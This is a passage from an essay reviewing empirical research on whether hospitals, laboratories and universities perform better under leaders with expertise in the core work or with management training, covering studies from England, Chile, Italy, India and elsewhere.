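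English boards had to include a medical director and a nursing director, so every board had some clinical expertise. The study therefore compared boards that had a few clinicians with boards that had more. The chief executive's own background may have made no difference because a chief executive without medical training could rely on colleagues who had it. The study doesn't show that a hospital could do without clinicians on its board altogether.

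A later study, *Doctors in leadership roles*, provides stronger evidence of cause than a simple cross-section. It covers senior management teams at English acute hospital trusts from 2013 to 2017. The researchers matched trusts that were similar in measurable ways but had different numbers of doctors in senior management. They also used a method designed to allow for the possibility that good results attract doctors, rather than doctors producing good results. Trusts with a "critical mass" of doctors on the team had better patient experience scores and lower infection rates, though the trusts may still have differed in unmeasured ways.

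American studies of hospital boards mostly link having doctors as members to better care. Bai and Krishnan found that non-profit hospitals without doctors on their boards were more likely to provide poorer care. In a study of 490 hospitals, Jiang and colleagues found better care and mortality results where more doctors sat on the board's quality committee. Other studies linked doctors on boards to more free care for patients who could not pay. But Brickley and colleagues found that non-profit hospitals with more doctors on the board received less in donations, perhaps because donors feared the doctors would use the money for their own benefit.

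Doctors may improve care by introducing better systems for checking it. In *The involvement of medical doctors in hospital governance* (2016), Rotar, Botje and colleagues asked 1,670 leading doctors at 188 hospitals in seven countries how much say they had in management decisions, from none to the final decision. They also asked each hospital's quality manager how far the hospital had put into practice measures such as infection protocols, staff training and the analysis of patients' feedback. Hospitals where doctors had more formal responsibility for strategic decisions had more developed quality systems. This doesn't show that their patients did better, and a hospital that takes quality seriously may both build such systems and give its doctors more power.

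In *Does Management Matter in Healthcare?* (2014), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied managers in general rather than just board members. They scored hospitals in several countries on their management practices, much as other researchers had scored British university departments. Hospitals where a larger share of managers had clinical degrees scored higher, so clinical knowledge and good management tended to occur together. But the scores measure only the quality of management, and better-managed hospitals may find it easier to persuade clinicians to become managers. Sarto and Veronesi judged an earlier international report that the three economists co-wrote to be limited in scope and methodologically weak.

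More recent evidence from England gives less reason to think that having doctors on the board improves hospitals by itself. *Does (professional) leadership matter for staff satisfaction?* (Veronesi, Jacobsen and Altanlar, 2025) used eight years of NHS data and found no direct link between having professionals such as doctors on the board and staff satisfaction. The relationship depended on how much managerial experience those professionals had and how well connected the board members were with one another. Staff satisfaction is only one outcome, and a doctor might improve care without making staff happier.

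### Following chief executives between hospitals

Tracking leaders as they move between hospitals provides a better test. In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019) followed people who had run more than one English public hospital between 2000 and 2014. The NHS suited this approach because its chief executives moved often, typically staying in a post for about three years. Of the 469 chief executives in the data, 95 had spent at least two years at each of two hospitals.

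Janke and colleagues looked for a leader fixed effect, using a model of roughly this form:

performance = hospital's usual level + national level that year + measured circumstances + chief executive's effect + everything else

The measured circumstances include the number of beds, the hospital's technology and the ages of its patients. Each chief executive's effect is essentially the average amount by which the hospitals did better or worse than expected while that person ran them.

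Suppose we expect hospital A to score 60 and hospital B to score 50, and the same chief executive runs each for three years. If they score 66 and 56 under her, she probably deserves the credit. If they score 66 and 50, something else probably went right at A while she was there. Averaging the two differences would still give her an effect of three points, so a chief executive can appear to have an effect even when only one of her hospitals did better than expected.

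Janke and colleagues think this happened in their data. They grouped 14 measures of hospital performance into inputs such as staff per bed, throughput such as waiting times, and clinical outcomes such as deaths after a heart attack. They also looked at staff satisfaction and the hospital's financial surplus. Standard tests showed statistically significant differences between chief executives on all these measures.

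They then used a computer to assign the chief executives to hospitals at random, repeated this 100 times and ran the same tests. The tests found significant effects every time, although the random assignments could not have affected the hospitals. On clinical outcomes, the tests found individually significant effects for 28 per cent of chief executives in the real data, compared with an average of 32 per cent under random assignment.

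A more direct check is whether chief executives who beat expectations at their first hospital also did so at their second. In the table below, a coefficient of 1 means that, on average, a chief executive's whole advantage carried over, and 0 means that none of it did.

| Measure | Coefficient linking first and second hospital | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Throughput | 0.20 | 0.11 |
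| Clinical outcomes | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Staff satisfaction | −0.07 | 0.11 |
| Financial surplus | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chief executive's pay | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Only pay clearly carried over when chief executives moved from one hospital to another. The coefficient for throughput is borderline significant, and Janke and colleagues suspect it reflects whom the boards chose more than what the chief executives did. The estimate for surplus is too imprecise to be of much use. Random variation over a few years would bring all these figures closer to zero, so they do not prove that chief executives had no effect, but they make a large effect on clinical outcomes unlikely.

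Good chief executives might look ordinary at their second hospital if the most troubled hospitals tended to hire them. Janke and colleagues tested this using four signs of trouble: a poor official rating, weak finances, a merger, and a long-term private contract for a large building project. They found only one significant result in 16 comparisons. Chief executives who had done well on throughput were less likely to move to a merged hospital. This kind of sorting therefore doesn't seem to explain the lack of an effect.

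Short tenures may explain some of it. In a VoxEU summary, Janke, Propper and Sadun reported that chief executives who stayed longer than average seemed to have more success in changing their hospitals. Those who moved often enough to enter the main analysis had spent a median of four years in a post, and Goodall thought that even five years might be too short to change a university. NHS chief executives also had to meet government targets, which may have left them less room to do things differently. Leaders may matter more elsewhere, since deaths in Chile's public hospitals fell after the government changed how it recruited and paid their chief executives.

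Janke and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*. They again found little evidence that top directors affected what their hospitals produced, and again concluded that the sorting of directors into poorly performing hospitals did not explain this result.

Even if chief executives in general make little difference, the English data do not quite show that the same is true of doctors, because they include so few of them. Only 7 per cent of the chief executives were doctors, while another 17 per cent were nurses or other health professionals. Of the 95 people whom Janke and colleagues followed between hospitals, five were doctors. Even if all five had been excellent, the overall results would have looked much the same. The 2013 study of English boards may have had the same problem, since about 22 per cent of its chief executives had a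 clinical background and many of them were probably nurses.

### Did the doctors' advantage move with them?

Janke, Propper and Sadun did find one advantage for doctors. According to their VoxEU summary, medically trained chief executives delivered higher clinical quality at teaching hospitals. Chief executives with private-sector experience produced better finances at hospitals that faced more competition. But neither group kept its advantage after moving to another type of hospital.

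The advantage may have come from how well the chief executive's background suited the hospital. Teaching hospitals employ many senior specialists and often carry out research, so a chief executive may need medical knowledge there more than at a general hospital with simpler work. That would fit Goodall's view that demanding work calls for leaders with more expertise. It fits less well with the broader claim that hospitals do better under doctors, since treating patients is the core work of both kinds of hospital.

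Alternatively, the doctors may never have caused the higher quality. A teaching hospital that was already improving might have found it easier to recruit a doctor as chief executive, and would then have kept its improvement when the doctor left. Janke and colleagues conclude more generally that employers may overestimate how much a chief executive can change regardless of circumstances.

Janke and colleagues estimated that being a doctor added almost £14,000 a year to a hospital chief executive's pay, or about £5,500 after correcting for sampling error. Boards may have believed that doctors would run their hospitals better, or they may have had to compete with what senior doctors could earn by treating patients. So few of the chief executives who moved between hospitals were doctors that we can hardly tell from the English data whether the extra money was well spent.

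## When does management training matter more than expertise in the work?

English hospitals have had too few doctors as chief executives for their records to settle whether doctors do the job better. In Chile, by contrast, doctors held 99 per cent of the chief executive posts in public hospitals in 2004, although no law reserved the posts for them. The government then changed how it hired senior managers, and people with other backgrounds began to run some of the hospitals. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) examines what happened to the patients.

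Their study comes closer to an experiment than the other research on hospital chief executives. It also distinguishes a medical degree from management training, which most of that research does not.

### Chile's hiring reform

In 2003 a scandal over illegal payments to senior officials led Chile's Congress to overhaul how the state chose its top managers. Until then, the head of each regional health service could appoint hospital chief executives more or less at will. Under the new system, the Civil Service advertises each post online and in a national newspaper, and a recruitment firm grades the applicants. A committee interviews the best and sends three names to the head of the health service, who chooses one.

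The reform also raised chief executives' pay by about 25 per cent and introduced performance contracts, but the contracts were weak. Chief executives lost 1.5 per cent of a year's pay if they scored below 95 per cent against their targets, and 7 per cent if they scored below 65 per cent. About 70 per cent of the scores were 95 or higher, and hardly any were below 65.

The first hospitals adopted the system in late 2005, and 88 of the 182 in the study had done so by the end of 2019. The government gave priority to larger hospitals, but each hospital switched only when it next filled the post, which often happened after a change of government. Muñoz and Otero filed several hundred freedom of information requests to find out who had run each hospital in each month, then combined the answers with records of about 16.5 million hospital stays.

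### Comparing hospitals before and after

Muñoz and Otero used difference-in-differences, which is harder when hospitals adopt a reform at different times. Suppose hospital A adopts the reform in 2008, hospital B adopts it in 2010, and the reform is still lowering A's death rate in 2011. If we used A as the comparison for B, we would subtract A's continuing fall from B's and underestimate the reform's effect at B.

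To avoid this, they built a separate comparison for each adopting hospital. They followed it from six quarters before adoption to twelve quarters after, alongside hospitals that had not yet adopted the reform. They then stacked all these comparisons into one dataset. The same hospital can serve as a comparison for many others, so about 10,000 quarterly records became more than 200,000 observations. (Their standard errors allow for the repetition.) The model has roughly this form:

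log death rate = hospital's usual level + national level that quarter + mix of patients + β × reform + everything else

The reform variable is 1 once a hospital has adopted the new system and 0 before that, so β is the reform's effect on the logarithm of the death rate. Muñoz and Otero estimated β at −0.081, with a standard error of 0.024, which means the death rate fell by about 8 per cent. Before the reform, 2.58 of every 100 patients in the adopting hospitals died, so the reform saved about two lives per 1,000 admissions.

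A hospital could improve this figure by sending dying patients home, but the death rate also fell when Muñoz and Otero counted deaths anywhere within 28 days of admission. It went from 3.87 to 3.66 per 100, again a drop of about two per 1,000. The effect is large compared with those of other policies. In their online appendix, they cite an American study in which a 10 per cent rise in public payments to hospitals cut deaths among older emergency patients by 6 per cent. The hiring reform cut deaths by 11 per cent in a roughly similar group of Chilean patients.

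Earlier trends also support the estimate. The adopting hospitals were larger and had slightly higher death rates, but in the year before adoption their death rates and patients were changing no differently from the comparison hospitals'. A new chief executive alone doesn't seem to improve a hospital either, since replacing the chief executive before the reform had no effect on deaths.

### Did the patients change?

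Hospitals can also lower their death rates by treating healthier people. Chile's rules leave little room for this, because patients in the public system cannot choose their hospital and hospitals cannot legally select patients. To check for it, Muñoz and Otero used patients' age, sex, insurance and illnesses to predict how many would die at each hospital. Predicted deaths barely changed after the reform, while the ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell by about 8.5 per cent.

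Patients' recorded illnesses may not fully reflect how sick they were. But if the new chief executives had been turning away the sickest patients, deaths would probably have risen at nearby hospitals or at home, and Muñoz and Otero found no sign of either. They also found a similar fall in deaths among poorer patients, who cannot easily go to a private hospital.

Infections, length of stay and emergency readmissions did not change significantly, so hospitals do not seem to have cut deaths by letting other care get worse. The readmissions estimate is imprecise, though, and does not rule out a rise or fall of more than 10 per cent.

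### Which chief executives did better?

By 2019 doctors held only 53 per cent of the chief executive posts at hospitals that had adopted the reform. The reform cut the share held by doctors without management training by about 30 percentage points, from 69 per cent just before adoption. But the share held by doctors with a postgraduate qualification in management rose by about 15 points, from 20 per cent. The share held by people with a first degree in a management subject rose by more than 20 points, from 5 per cent.

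Muñoz and Otero define management training broadly. They count first degrees in public administration, business, economics, accounting and engineering, as well as postgraduate qualifications from master's degrees to short executive courses. So a chief executive with "management training" might be an engineer, or a surgeon who had taken a diploma.

They then estimated the reform's effect separately for hospitals whose new chief executives had different backgrounds.

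| Chief executive after the reform | Change in log death rate | Standard error | Approximate change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with management training | −0.096 | 0.032 | −9% |
| Non-doctor with management training | −0.085 | 0.033 | −8% |
| No management training | −0.029 | 0.022 | −3% |

Deaths fell by similar amounts under chief executives with management training, whether or not they were doctors, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.792). Under chief executives without the training, the fall was small and not statistically significant. The difference between chief executives with and without the training was significant (p = 0.012).

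These results fit Goodall's view that a great specialist must also be able to manage, because the hospitals whose chief executives lacked management training improved least. They give less support to her claim with Pogrebna that expertise is essential even among leaders with equal management experience. Comparing doctors and non-doctors who all had management training is a fairly close test of that claim, and it shows no clear benefit from a medical degree.

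The doctors who had studied management did at least as well as the non-doctors, so it would be wrong to conclude that managers did better than doctors. Columbia Business School, where Otero teaches, nonetheless credits much of the improvement to leaders with formal training "in management rather than medicine" in its summary of the research.

### Why a medical degree may still matter

The comparison is too imprecise to show that a medical degree makes no difference. The two estimates differ by 0.011, and the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.042 for that difference. The data are compatible with deaths falling about 9 percentage points further under the doctors, or about 7 points further under the non-doctors. Either gap would be about as large as the effect of the reform itself.

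The non-doctors may also have been unusually able. The heads of the health services made the final choice, and Muñoz and Otero describe them as doctors who believed that doctors made better chief executives. To be chosen, a non-doctor probably had to be clearly stronger than the doctors on the shortlist. If so, a typical non-doctor with the same training would do less well than these did, and the comparison understates the value of medical knowledge.

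The result for management training has a similar problem, because nobody assigned the training at random. Muñoz and Otero point out that better managers may be more likely to study management, in which case the qualification would identify good managers without making them better. A board could still use the qualification to choose between candidates, but it might gain nothing by sending its existing chief executive on a management course.

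The chief executive of a Chilean public hospital manages staff, money, buildings and equipment, while doctors treat the patients. In a Civil Service survey, one doctor who ran a hospital warned that doctors could tell a chief executive without medical training, "You don't understand this, you can't comment". Doctors may sometimes have said this, but hospitals under trained non-doctors still improved. This doesn't show that a hospital could do without medical expertise, because every one of these hospitals had plenty of it below the chief executive and usually some above.

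Management training was also scarcer than medical expertise among hospital chief executives in Chile. Before the reform, nearly all of them had a medical degree, but only 28 per cent of those at the adopting hospitals had any training in management. Appointing another doctor therefore added little that a hospital lacked, though a doctor might add more in a country where professional managers run most hospitals.

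The new chief executives may have helped mainly by keeping the doctors they had. After the reform, fewer doctors left the hospitals each year, while turnover among other staff did not noticeably change. Other researchers have linked lower turnover among doctors and nurses to fewer deaths in English hospitals. Muñoz and Otero found no change in staff wages, and suggest that the new chief executives offered doctors better conditions, such as flexible hours. A chief executive probably wouldn't need medical training to do that. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it is based on conversations with managers and doctors, and the staffing records begin only in 2011.

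### Better managers, or better-paid ones?

The reform changed hiring and pay together, so some of its effect may have come from higher pay, which could attract better candidates or make the same people work harder. Muñoz and Otero had no records of who applied before the reform, so they cannot say how much of the improvement in appointments came from pay and how much from open competition.

At 13 of the 88 hospitals, the existing chief executive won the competition and stayed on under the new terms, which allows a test of whether higher pay increased effort. Deaths did not fall at these hospitals (estimate 0.016, standard error 0.039), whereas they fell by almost 7 per cent where the chief executive changed. Thirteen hospitals are too few to rule out a modest improvement, but a 2016 law that raised pay by about 15 per cent for newly appointed chief executives who were doctors also had no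 visible effect on deaths. The reform seems to have worked by changing who got the job.

Muñoz and Otero also tried to measure each chief executive's ability directly, using leader fixed effects. They estimate that the reform raised appointees' ability by a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to cut deaths by 5.5 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the main result. Only 78 of the 673 chief executives in this analysis moved between hospitals, and similar tests in the English study found apparent effects even when a computer had assigned the leaders at random. Muñoz and Otero do not report that check. They show that death rates changed as predicted when a better or worse chief executive arrived, but they seem to have calculated the predictions from the same death rates.

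### Italian doctors who train to manage

The Chilean doctors with management training were hybrid leaders, and most had presumably practised medicine before they studied management. Italy's medical specialty in public health prepares doctors for management much earlier. A 1938 law required hospital medical directors to have qualifications in hygiene, and public health specialists gradually took over much of hospital management. Since 1995 their national curriculum has emphasised planning, personnel and other management subjects. Many doctors who choose the specialty would rather run hospitals than treat patients.

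Sarto, Veronesi and Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Organizing professionals and their impact on performance*, studied the chief executives of 90 to 96 Italian public hospitals a year from 2008 to 2010. About 59 per cent were doctors, and half of those were public health specialists. Overall, hospitals run by doctors had shorter stays and fewer unnecessary admissions. Their odds of having shorter stays than the median were about five times those of otherwise similar hospitals run by non-doctors. But they also had lower operating margins and higher costs per bed, although these financial differences were significant only at the 10 per cent level, weaker than the usual standard.

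Hospitals run by public health specialists also had shorter stays, but they did not differ significantly from other hospitals in unnecessary admissions or finances. Sarto and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors with management training can improve care without weakening a hospital's finances. But they compared the public health specialists with all other chief executives, both doctors and non-doctors, so their comparison does not isolate what management training adds to a medical degree.

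The specialists may also have had less clinical expertise than other doctors. Goodall would probably not count many of them as experts, because they left clinical work early or never did much of it. Sarto and colleagues point out that public health is among the least prestigious fields in medicine, and that other doctors may see its members as knowing less medicine. If so, these specialists gave up some of the credibility a doctor is supposed to bring to the job in exchange for management training.

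The Italian and Chilean findings can both be right, because the non-doctors in the two countries had different training. In Chile, trained non-doctors did about as well as trained doctors. About half of the Italian non-doctors had degrees in law or political science, and their hospitals had significantly longer stays, though also higher operating margins. A law degree is not training in how to run a hospital. The Chilean results are more reliable. In the Italian study, Sarto and colleagues mostly compared different hospitals over the same short period, and they acknowledge that a short stay can mean that a hospital sent a patient home too soon.

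### Business degrees in private firms

*Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) found that firms in the United States and Denmark that appointed a chief executive with a business degree did not then increase output, investment or employment faster than other firms. This is evidence against the idea that management training benefits organisations in general.

Within five years of such an appointment, wages fell by 6 per cent in the United States and 3 per cent in Denmark. The labour share, the part of a firm's income that goes to its workers, fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark. Beforehand, these firms had been on similar paths to firms that made no such appointment. Acemoglu and colleagues also studied changes of leader caused by retirement or death, which usually have little to do with how the firm is doing.

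An earlier version of the paper, from 2022, bears more directly on managerial ability. Acemoglu and colleagues reported that when firms had new opportunities to export, managers with business degrees were no better than others at increasing sales or profits. They also studied how role models influenced Danish students' choice of a business degree, and concluded that differences in how managers treated workers came from business education itself, not only from the kind of person who studies business.

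Business education apparently changed what managers did without making their firms more productive, yet hospitals in Chile improved under trained managers. Muñoz and Otero suggest the difference arose because public pay scales prevented Chilean chief executives from cutting wages. They add that people who choose to manage public hospitals may care more about the hospital's purpose.

The untrained chief executives in the two settings probably differed too. In Chile they were mostly doctors, whereas a private firm's chief executive who lacks a business degree has usually spent years managing people and budgets, so a degree may add little. This would also explain why training can help at lower levels, where managers have had less practice. Muñoz and Otero cite research by the economist Michela Giorcelli in which training supervisors and middle managers at American factories during wartime significantly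 improved performance.

### What good managers add to a team

A qualification is only a rough sign of management skill. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) measured the skill itself by assigning managers to teams at random. They brought 555 people, mostly students, to a laboratory at the University of Essex and put them in teams of one manager and two workers.

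Each team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. Its score was its lowest result across the three kinds, so a team that neglected one kind did badly. The manager decided who worked on what, could move people at any time, and also solved problems. Everyone had already taken individual tests on the same kinds of problem.

Each manager led four different teams in turn. If a manager's teams consistently scored higher than their members' test results predicted, the manager probably deserved the credit. After adjusting for everyone's skill at the problems, Weidmann and colleagues found that a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations (p = 0.03). Without the adjustment, the figure was 0.28. That is about as much as a team gained when its workers' average skill at the problems was one standard deviation higher.

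A team also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher when its manager had scored one standard deviation higher on tests of the task itself. But the manager was one of only three people solving problems, so a skilled manager would raise the team's score just by getting more answers right, whereas a hospital's chief executive does not add to its output by performing operations. The experiment therefore does not show that knowing the task made anyone better at directing others.

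Weidmann and colleagues then asked which manager traits went with the part of a team's success that task skill could not explain. They looked mainly at the 90 managers they had chosen by lottery. The better managers tended to have higher fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and to do better on a test of economic decision-making, which measures how well people allocate scarce resources. The correlations were modest, at 0.22 and 0.23. Skill at reading emotions, age and work experience had no relationship with success. These results are provisional, because the group was small and Weidmann and colleagues tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests.

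The best managers noticed when one kind of problem was falling behind, kept their workers motivated and gave people the problems they were good at. Managers one standard deviation above average made about half as many monitoring errors as the others.

Many employers promote whoever is best at the work. Weidmann and colleagues calculated that choosing managers for their economic decision-making would produce better ones than choosing the best problem-solvers. However, their measure of a manager's contribution excluded the benefit of being good at the problems, so the comparison was bound to make task skill look less useful. People who most wanted to be in charge were no better at it than managers chosen by lottery. Their teams scored slightly lower, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

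The work in the experiment also didn't take years to learn, and every manager could do it. The experiment shows that management skill matters when leaders and workers have similar knowledge of the task, but it provides little evidence about leaders who know far less than their staff.

In a second study, Weidmann and colleagues tested store managers at a large South American grocery chain. The work was more realistic than in the first study, but the company did not assign managers at random. The researchers estimate that a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a store's annual sales by about a quarter, or $4.1 million. Economic decision-making was again the best predictor of a manager's performance. The researchers did not test how well the managers knew the grocery trade, so we cannot compare the value of that knowledge with the value of the general skills.

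Comparisons among existing managers can also make expertise look less useful than it is. Suppose a company promotes salespeople who either sell exceptionally well or have an obvious talent for leading. Nearly all the mediocre sellers it promotes will be talented leaders, while many of the star sellers will not be. A researcher who studied only the managers would find that the better sellers led worse, even if knowing how to sell helped everyone lead. Weidmann and colleagues cite research on sales managers that found this kind of bias. The same problem could arise in Chile if non-doctors had to be better managers than doctors to get the job.

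Good managers can also help by moving people into jobs that suit them. As evidence, Weidmann and colleagues cite the economist Virginia Minni's 2023 study of a multinational company, which compared teams as managers rotated between them. To find someone a better job, a manager has to judge what that person does well and what the job requires. A manager who has done similar work may find this easier, but evidence that good managers affect job moves does not by itself show how much of their judgement came from knowing the work.

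## Do research laboratories do better under scientifically able directors?

Few researchers have compared laboratories run by scientists with laboratories run by professional managers, probably because so few laboratories have a professional manager in charge. *Research and Development*, a study of corporate laboratories that draws on interviews, reports that companies usually give their central laboratories managers with degrees in science or engineering, and offer a managerial career ladder to scientists who want promotion. Once promoted, these scientists select projects and no longer do research themselves. Goodall might not consider those who were promoted early to be experts. As with university heads, comparing laboratory directors mostly means comparing scientists with other scientists.

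Companies as a whole vary more, since inventors run some and career managers run others. But inventors who run companies have often founded them, and a company built on its founder's patents will look inventive for years, whoever runs it. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore exaggerate what an inventor adds as chief executive.

### New directors in India's public laboratories

The best evidence that a laboratory's director matters comes from India. Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis (2019), in *Do Managers Matter?*, studied the 42 laboratories of the Council of Scientific and Industrial Research from 1994 to 2006. The laboratories employed about 12,500 scientific and technical staff. Until the 1980s their main job was to develop Indian versions of imported technologies, such as tractors and medicines.

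Raghunath Mashelkar became head of the council in 1994. He had previously run its chemical laboratory in Pune, which held 88 per cent of the foreign patents granted to the 42 laboratories. He wanted the others to patent their discoveries abroad too, and to license them to multinational companies. A central commission set scientists' salaries, so he could not raise them. Instead, the council promised staff 40 per cent of the revenue from licences and company projects, with the largest shares going to the inventors and their teams. In later data, the average payment to an inventor was about $2,200, or roughly 40 per cent of a senior scientist's annual salary.

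The money made little difference while the old directors were in charge. Choudhury and colleagues learned in interviews that these directors feared their institutes would become "labs on rent" for multinationals. The directors also controlled which equipment their scientists could buy, so they could stop projects they disliked.

Mashelkar could not simply dismiss the laboratory directors. They left at the end of a six-year contract or at age 60, whichever came first. Each laboratory therefore changed directors on a date that had little to do with how well it was doing. This removes much of the usual worry that boards replace leaders in a slump. However, Mashelkar chose the successors, and he approved only people who shared his aims. By 2000, new directors had taken over at 36 laboratories. Of the other six, four had merged into other laboratories, one had closed and one did no active research.

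Choudhury and colleagues compared laboratories before and after the change, using a model much like the one for Chile's hospitals, with a control for funding. Here β is the new director's effect on the logarithm of output. They measured foreign patent applications one year later and licensing revenue from multinationals two years later, because licences take time to negotiate. They report that patenting rose by 58 per cent and licensing revenue by 75 per cent.

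Those percentages are the values of β, 0.58 and 0.75, but a change in a logarithm approximates a percentage change only when it is small. A β of 0.58 multiplies output by e^0.58, or about 1.79, which is a rise of 79 per cent. For licensing revenue, the β of 0.75 is a rise of about 112 per cent.

Both estimates are very imprecise. The standard error for patents is 0.29, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no change to a tripling, and the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The licensing estimate has a standard error of 0.33 and is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the true effect could be anywhere from an increase of about 10 per cent to a quadrupling.

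The results also depend on the delay before output is measured. When Choudhury and colleagues measured patents after two years instead of one, β fell to 0.32 (p = 0.24). When they measured licensing revenue after one year instead of two, β for licensing fell to 0.30 (p = 0.44). They describe their results as qualitatively robust to these changes. Both estimates remain positive, but neither is statistically significant. The conclusion that output rose is therefore safer than any estimate of how much it rose.

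### Did the scientists do better research?

A director could raise the number of patents by taking scientists away from basic research. To check, Choudhury and colleagues gathered the publication records of 595 scientists and compared each one's output before and after the new director arrived. The table gives their estimates, with the logarithms converted into percentages. (A scientist has an h-index of 10 if ten of his or her papers have at least ten citations each.)

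| Measure for each scientist | Estimate (log) | Standard error | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-index | 0.160 | 0.074 | +17% |
| Articles | 0.111 | 0.058 | +12% |
| Co-authors | 0.104 | 0.048 | +11% |
| Citations | 0.220 | 0.135 | +25% |
| Techniques mentioned in abstracts | 0.035 | 0.037 | +4% |
| Positive wording in abstracts | 0.085 | 0.043 | +9% |

All six estimates are positive, so there is no sign that research suffered. But only the results for the h-index and co-authors are significant at the 5 per cent level. The rise in citations, which looks the largest, could easily be due to chance. When Choudhury and colleagues extended the data to cover 1990 to 2016 and included later changes of director, the estimates for the h-index, articles and citations were all smaller and none was significant. That version left out the controls for funding, so it does not fully replace the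 first.

The last row of the table is supposed to measure morale, on the theory that happier scientists write more cheerful abstracts. I would put little weight on it if the choice of words were all we had to go on, and it is. -

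## How could a leader's expertise raise the performance of others?

A vice chancellor does not write other people's papers and a hospital chief executive does not treat patients, so if experts make better leaders, either people work differently under them or different people come to work there. Most studies of universities and hospitals relate a leader's background to results some years later, without examining either explanation.

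A board would want to know how a leader's expertise improves other people's performance. If scholars succeed as leaders because staff respect a famous name, the board needs somebody famous. But if their advantage is that they can recognise promising candidates, a less famous person with the same ability might do just as well.

### What university heads told Goodall

Goodall interviewed 26 heads of universities and business schools in Britain and the United States. She names some of them, including Lawrence Summers and John Hood, in *Socrates in the Boardroom*. She drew four explanations from the interviews.

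The most commonly mentioned explanation is credibility. On this account, academics look at a new head's research record, conclude that this person understands their work and shares their values, and give way on matters they would otherwise fight. One British head, whose own research was of the highest grade, thought it important to be able to look colleagues in the eye when they moaned about having to raise research funds. If this is right, staff should resist an undistinguished head more than an eminent one who wants the same thing. The Chilean hospitals are evidence against a strong version of this explanation, since they improved about as much under trained non-doctors as under trained doctors.

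Goodall noticed that only heads with traditional academic careers stressed credibility. These heads may have overrated an advantage that only they had, or the others may have underrated it.

Heads also said that years of research had taught them what good research needs. A head who knows this should back better plans and spend money where it does most good. But Goodall's explanation also covers the possibility that scholars may simply care more about research and favour it over a university's other activities. A head who moved £5 million from student services to laboratories might well raise the university's research grades without any special judgement, and a manager with the same instructions could do it too. Goodall's count of top-rated departments would rise whether the head judged research better or just favoured it. Comparing individual departments would help separate the two. A chemist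 should judge plans for chemistry better than plans for history, so if history improved just as much under the chemist, close knowledge of the work could hardly be the main reason.

The third explanation is that expert heads can insist on a standard without seeming hypocritical, because they have met it themselves. *Why managers should not replace Socrates in the boardroom* (Goodall, 2010) quotes Patrick Harker, a former dean of the Wharton business school, as saying that "leaders are the final arbiters of quality". In this explanation, the head decides how good people must be to get a job or a promotion, and turns down those who fall short. Some British vice chancellors also kept publishing. One entered work in the national research assessment while in office, and reported gaining "extraordinary weight" with colleagues as a result. A chemist thought that scientists who stopped research could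 never return to it, so continuing is probably easier for heads from fields without laboratories. The explanation would be less plausible if eminent heads approved just as many weak candidates as other heads did.

Finally, a board that appoints a scholar signals to staff, applicants and donors that it values research. Good researchers then apply or decide to stay, and donors may give more. This effect doesn't depend on what the scholar does in the job, so applications from strong researchers should start to rise soon after the announcement. A rise that began only years later would have a different cause.

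George Bain, who had led two business schools and Queen's University Belfast, told Goodall that the right choice depends on a university's current standing and the standing it wants. A second-tier university that wants to improve its research may need a first-tier academic as its leader. That fits the signalling explanation quite well, because appointing another eminent scholar to lead Princeton would tell people nothing new. But a board that wants to send this signal will probably also spend more on research, and the spending may account for most of any improvement.

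### Hiring and working conditions

The theory that Goodall later developed with Bäker adds two more explanations, though both had already come up in the interviews.

Expert leaders may hire better people. Several British heads told Goodall that they took part in most appointments, and one recalled that top scholars, when approached, would ask who else was in the department. A distinguished head may therefore be better at spotting and attracting strong candidates, and each good arrival makes the next easier to recruit. Goodall suspects that managers, too, hire people like themselves. She notes that the number of managers at British universities rose by 33 per cent between 2004 and 2009, while academic staff grew by only 10 per cent. However, she does not show that the number of managers grew faster at universities run by managers. A better test would measure how much of a department's improvement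 came from new arrivals and how much from existing staff. If nearly all of it came from existing staff, better hiring could not explain it.

Expert leaders may also create conditions in which specialists work well. In *Feline Followers and "Umbrella Carriers"*, Bäker and Goodall (2020) draw on Gjerde and Alvesson's interviews with heads of department in British business schools, who described themselves as carrying an umbrella to shelter their staff from senior management's demands. Bäker and Goodall suggest that strong researchers who become heads still think of themselves as academics, and so absorb or deflect paperwork. Their staff would then have more time for research, enjoy their jobs more and be less likely to leave. This explanation would fail if staff under eminent heads had no more research time than other staff.

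### Bosses who know the job

Researchers have tested the effect on staff mainly by asking people how satisfied they are. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) used surveys in which British and young American workers rated their jobs and their bosses. The table shows how much job satisfaction rose with each one-step increase in the boss's rating on a four-point scale, for example from "true" to "very true". The last column divides that increase by the standard deviation of satisfaction in the full sample.

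| Workers | What they rated | Extra satisfaction per step | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,604 in Britain | Boss could do the worker's job | 0.13 (7-point scale) | 0.12 |
| The same 1,604 | Boss knows his or her own job well | 0.31 (7-point scale) | 0.28 |
| United States, 27,537 answers | Boss is competent | 0.24 (4-point scale) | 0.32 |
| The same answers, comparing each worker with himself or herself over time | Boss is competent | 0.20 (4-point scale) | 0.26 |
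| United States, 3,275 answers from workers who kept the same job and employer | Boss is competent | 0.12 (4-point scale) | 0.16 |

All five results are statistically significant. The two British questions come close to separating knowledge of the staff's work from skill at being a boss. When Artz and colleagues entered both in the same regression, the figure for being able to do the worker's job fell from 0.13 to about 0.06, while the figure for knowing one's own job barely fell, from 0.31 to 0.28. British workers therefore seem to have cared only a little about whether the boss could do their job. Artz and colleagues treat both questions as measures of technical competence, but a boss's own job is partly to supervise, so workers who say that the boss does it well may be praising good management.

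Another measure depends less on opinion. Among 6,298 young Americans in 1990, those whose bosses had worked their way up, or had started or owned the company, were 0.047 points more satisfied on the four-point scale, a difference of only about 0.06 standard deviations.

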